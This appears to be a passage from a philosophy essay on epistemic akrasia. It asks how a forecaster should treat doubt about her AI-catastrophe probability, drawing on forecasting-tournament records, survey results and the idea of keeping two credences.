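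The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI discussed the same arguments. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), put it at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise one another's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Most of the disagreement wasn't about anything the researchers expected to see by 2030. The two groups had different backgrounds and so didn't have identical evidence, but a forecaster who learns of the gap still has good reason to doubt that she knows what the shared evidence supports.

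The forecaster's evidence may not support a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, by the research centre CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you should be that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6. Someone who thought each unknown side equally likely to have a star or not would say (1 + 1.5) ÷ 6, or about 0.42. CSET thinks ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and that methods which report both ends of a range are often better than a single probability. If the forecaster's evidence supports everything from 0.1 to 0.6, she is wrong to think it supports only one end of that range. Her 0.6 might then be permissible and her doubt about it mistaken.

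She might also doubt her credence because she can't justify it to other people. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks whether any published estimate is justified. Its standard is partly political, since it holds that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. She could agree that 0.6 fails this test and still keep it, because the justification a government needs for a ban differs from the justification she needs for a credence. Her doubt would then be like Chitra's doubt about her sandwich, which Christensen thinks gives Chitra no reason to expect harm.

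### What forecasting records show about her reliability

Finally, the forecaster might doubt her own reliability. Aisha's doubt points to 0.5 because she is equally likely to have picked either of two opposite answers. But if the forecaster learned only that her forecasts were erratic, too high as often as too low and by similar amounts, she would have no reason to prefer a lower figure to 0.6. Moving to 0.5 whenever one's judgment is poor would also absurdly raise a forecast of 0.02 to 0.5.

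Survey answers can be unreliable in this way. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median date was 2047 for machines matching humans at all tasks, but 2116 for full automation of human labour. If the two questions are as similar as they look, at least one answer must be badly wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

McCutcheon (2018) argues in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* that an ideal thinker makes only random errors, and that Christensen and Elga overlook this when they use the clock example. Defenders of those uses can still accept the distinction between random and systematic error. A forecaster who knows that she tends to guess too high should already have corrected for it. If her 0.7 comes from a known bias, she has failed to correct her 0.6.

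A good record of how similar forecasts turned out would make it easy to establish whether her probability is too high. Suppose she had given a probability of 0.6 to each of ten similar events and only one had happened. That result is about 250 times as likely if such events happen 10% of the time as if they happen 60% of the time. But there have been no AI catastrophes, so she has to rely on records of forecasts about other things.

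Records of AI forecasts mostly show people underestimating progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score came from solving only five of 15 problems, but the Institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

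An earlier tournament had similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four questions about AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. But they overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

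People who worry about AI have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. As a group, the forecasters predicted a best score of 40% on one set of hard maths problems, and it was 40.7%. They expected the three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. If the forecaster resembles these people, she has reason to expect that she will overestimate some things and underestimate others.

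It is also unclear how errors about AI progress affect estimates of catastrophe. Someone who underestimates AI may underestimate the danger, or how much AI will help people prevent it. The Institute found no significant correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the forecaster can't choose between 0.6 and 0.1 by finding out which figure the better forecasters prefer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises the same difficulty for AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how much of this success will carry over to unusual ones.

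Records are more useful when they reveal a particular mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own predictions and found that the early ones were too slow. He had forecast a score of 32% on the maths problems by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 94% by September. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the recent, faster rate of progress and the older one, because in early 2025 he hadn't known which to expect. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings. He corrected for both mistakes, and his later forecasts were better.

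Todd's halfway forecasts are much like the forecaster's move to 0.25. He averaged two possibilities, and one of them turned out to be right. This doesn't show that averaging was a mistake. Someone who doesn't know which of two answers is correct can expect their average to miss both, but she uses it to avoid the larger error of choosing the wrong one.

### Forecasters who give two figures

Some people who discuss AI risk deliberately keep two probability estimates. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines your independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people disagree with you. It can reflect their reasons, but not the fact that they hold their opinions. Your all-things-considered belief can reflect both. He recommends keeping track of both beliefs and being willing to report the first even when it differs from other people's. According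 to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the philosopher and doctor Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at more than 50% on his independent impression, but at 10–20% once he allows for what other people think. These figures are close to the forecaster's 0.6 and 0.25. Giving both isn't akratic, because Hinton has only one credence in the claim, the 10–20%. The higher figure is what his credence would be if he set aside other people's opinions.

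*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes a larger adjustment. Its author gave a probability to each of 11 claims and calculated an "inside view" figure of 37.5%. This seemed "far too high", so he applied discounts for biases and for factors his model had left out, and got 3.38%. The 17.42% in the title is a later figure. The discounts divided his odds by about 17, whereas moving from 0.6 to 0.25 divides the odds by 4.5. If he had a reason to think that his model overstated the risk, such as a claim it had left out, he was right to lower the figure. His feeling that the number was too high is weaker evidence, though it may count for something if such feelings of his have usually been right. In either case he avoided akrasia, because he treated 37.5% as the output of a model and not as his own credence.

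The forecaster can't always use this solution. An independent impression sets aside only the fact that others disagree. If she doubts her 0.6 because she can't tell which past cases to compare AI with, her doubt doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion, so even her independent impression should be nearer 0.25. She would also be akratic if she told people that her considered view was 0.25 but planned her savings and career as though it were 0.6.

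Two figures may also be answers to different questions. Paul Christiano (2023), in *My views on "doom"*, gives separate probabilities for people dying and for humanity having a bad future, since AI systems could take over without killing everyone. Someone who puts the chance of a bad future at 0.6 and thinks her evidence supports 0.1 for mass death has no conflict to resolve. Some figures may not express credences. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have a settled probability of catastrophe, even if they write one down for a survey. Such a researcher can't be akratic about the figure, since he doesn't believe it.

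### A forecaster who says 0.02

Doubt about a low figure raises the same problem. Suppose a man's credence in catastrophe is 0.02, and he is 0.3 confident that his evidence supports 0.02 and 0.7 confident that it supports 0.1. His estimate of the credence his evidence supports is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.076, so Rational Reflection requires him to nearly quadruple his credence. Level-splitters would let him keep 0.02 only if his evidence supports it, and Titelbaum would find the same faults in him as in the woman who says 0.6. He can't defend 0.02 by saying that people who predict catastrophe have the burden of proof, because that is a claim about which prior to start from, and he already doubts that his evidence supports so low a figure.

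The forecaster's figures may reflect doubt about the world rather than about her evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she accepts both figures and thinks the two scenarios equally likely, her credence should be 6%. Keeping it at 2% would violate the laws of probability, whatever she thinks about rationality.

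In this case, news that forecasters underestimated progress is ordinary evidence about AI for him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example. In spring 2026 the median expert forecast that by the end of the year the best AI system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR measured one system at 3.1 hours. If this makes him think rapid progress is more likely, his credence in catastrophe should rise too, even if he has no doubts about his own judgment.

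The defects that make high akratic credences look strange are hard to see in low ones like his. Horowitz's argument about misleading evidence has almost no force against him. Whether his evidence supports 0.02 or 0.1, it makes catastrophe unlikely, so it will mislead him only if a catastrophe happens. He thinks this has a probability of 0.02, and if he moved to 0.076 he would think it more likely that his evidence is misleading. On his own estimate, staying at 0.02 also adds only 0.056², or about 0.003, to his squared error, whereas staying at 0.6 adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the other forecaster's.

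He may have a good reason to think his figure is too low. People often reach small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. A commenter on *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects to this method because someone who is wrong about one stage is likely to be wrong about the others too. Suppose he thinks catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 0.46 given the ones before. Multiplying gives 0.46⁵, or about 0.02. Now suppose he thinks it equally likely that all five probabilities should be 0.8 or that all five should be 0.12, which still average 0.46. The chance of catastrophe is then the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.12⁵, or about 0.16, which is eight times as high. This doubt gives him a reason to raise his estimate, whereas doubt about his general reliability doesn't show whether he should raise or lower it.

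By contrast, a guest called Noah told Shapira in an interview that the risk of civilisational collapse from a distant, godlike superintelligence was about 1%. He added that people are bad at estimating small probabilities, "but it feels small". His warning about small probabilities is sensible, but it doesn't show whether 1% is too high or too low, and 0.02 and 0.076 probably feel equally small.

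The difference can still affect what someone does. Suppose a catastrophe would lose 100 units of value, and a precaution that uses 2 units would halve its probability. At a credence of 0.02 the precaution reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 unit, so the man would reject it, but at 0.076 it reduces the loss by 3.8 and he should accept it. The woman would accept it at either 0.6 or 0.25, where it reduces the expected loss by 30 or 12.5. Only his doubt would change the decision, even though her credence is much further from her estimate than his is.
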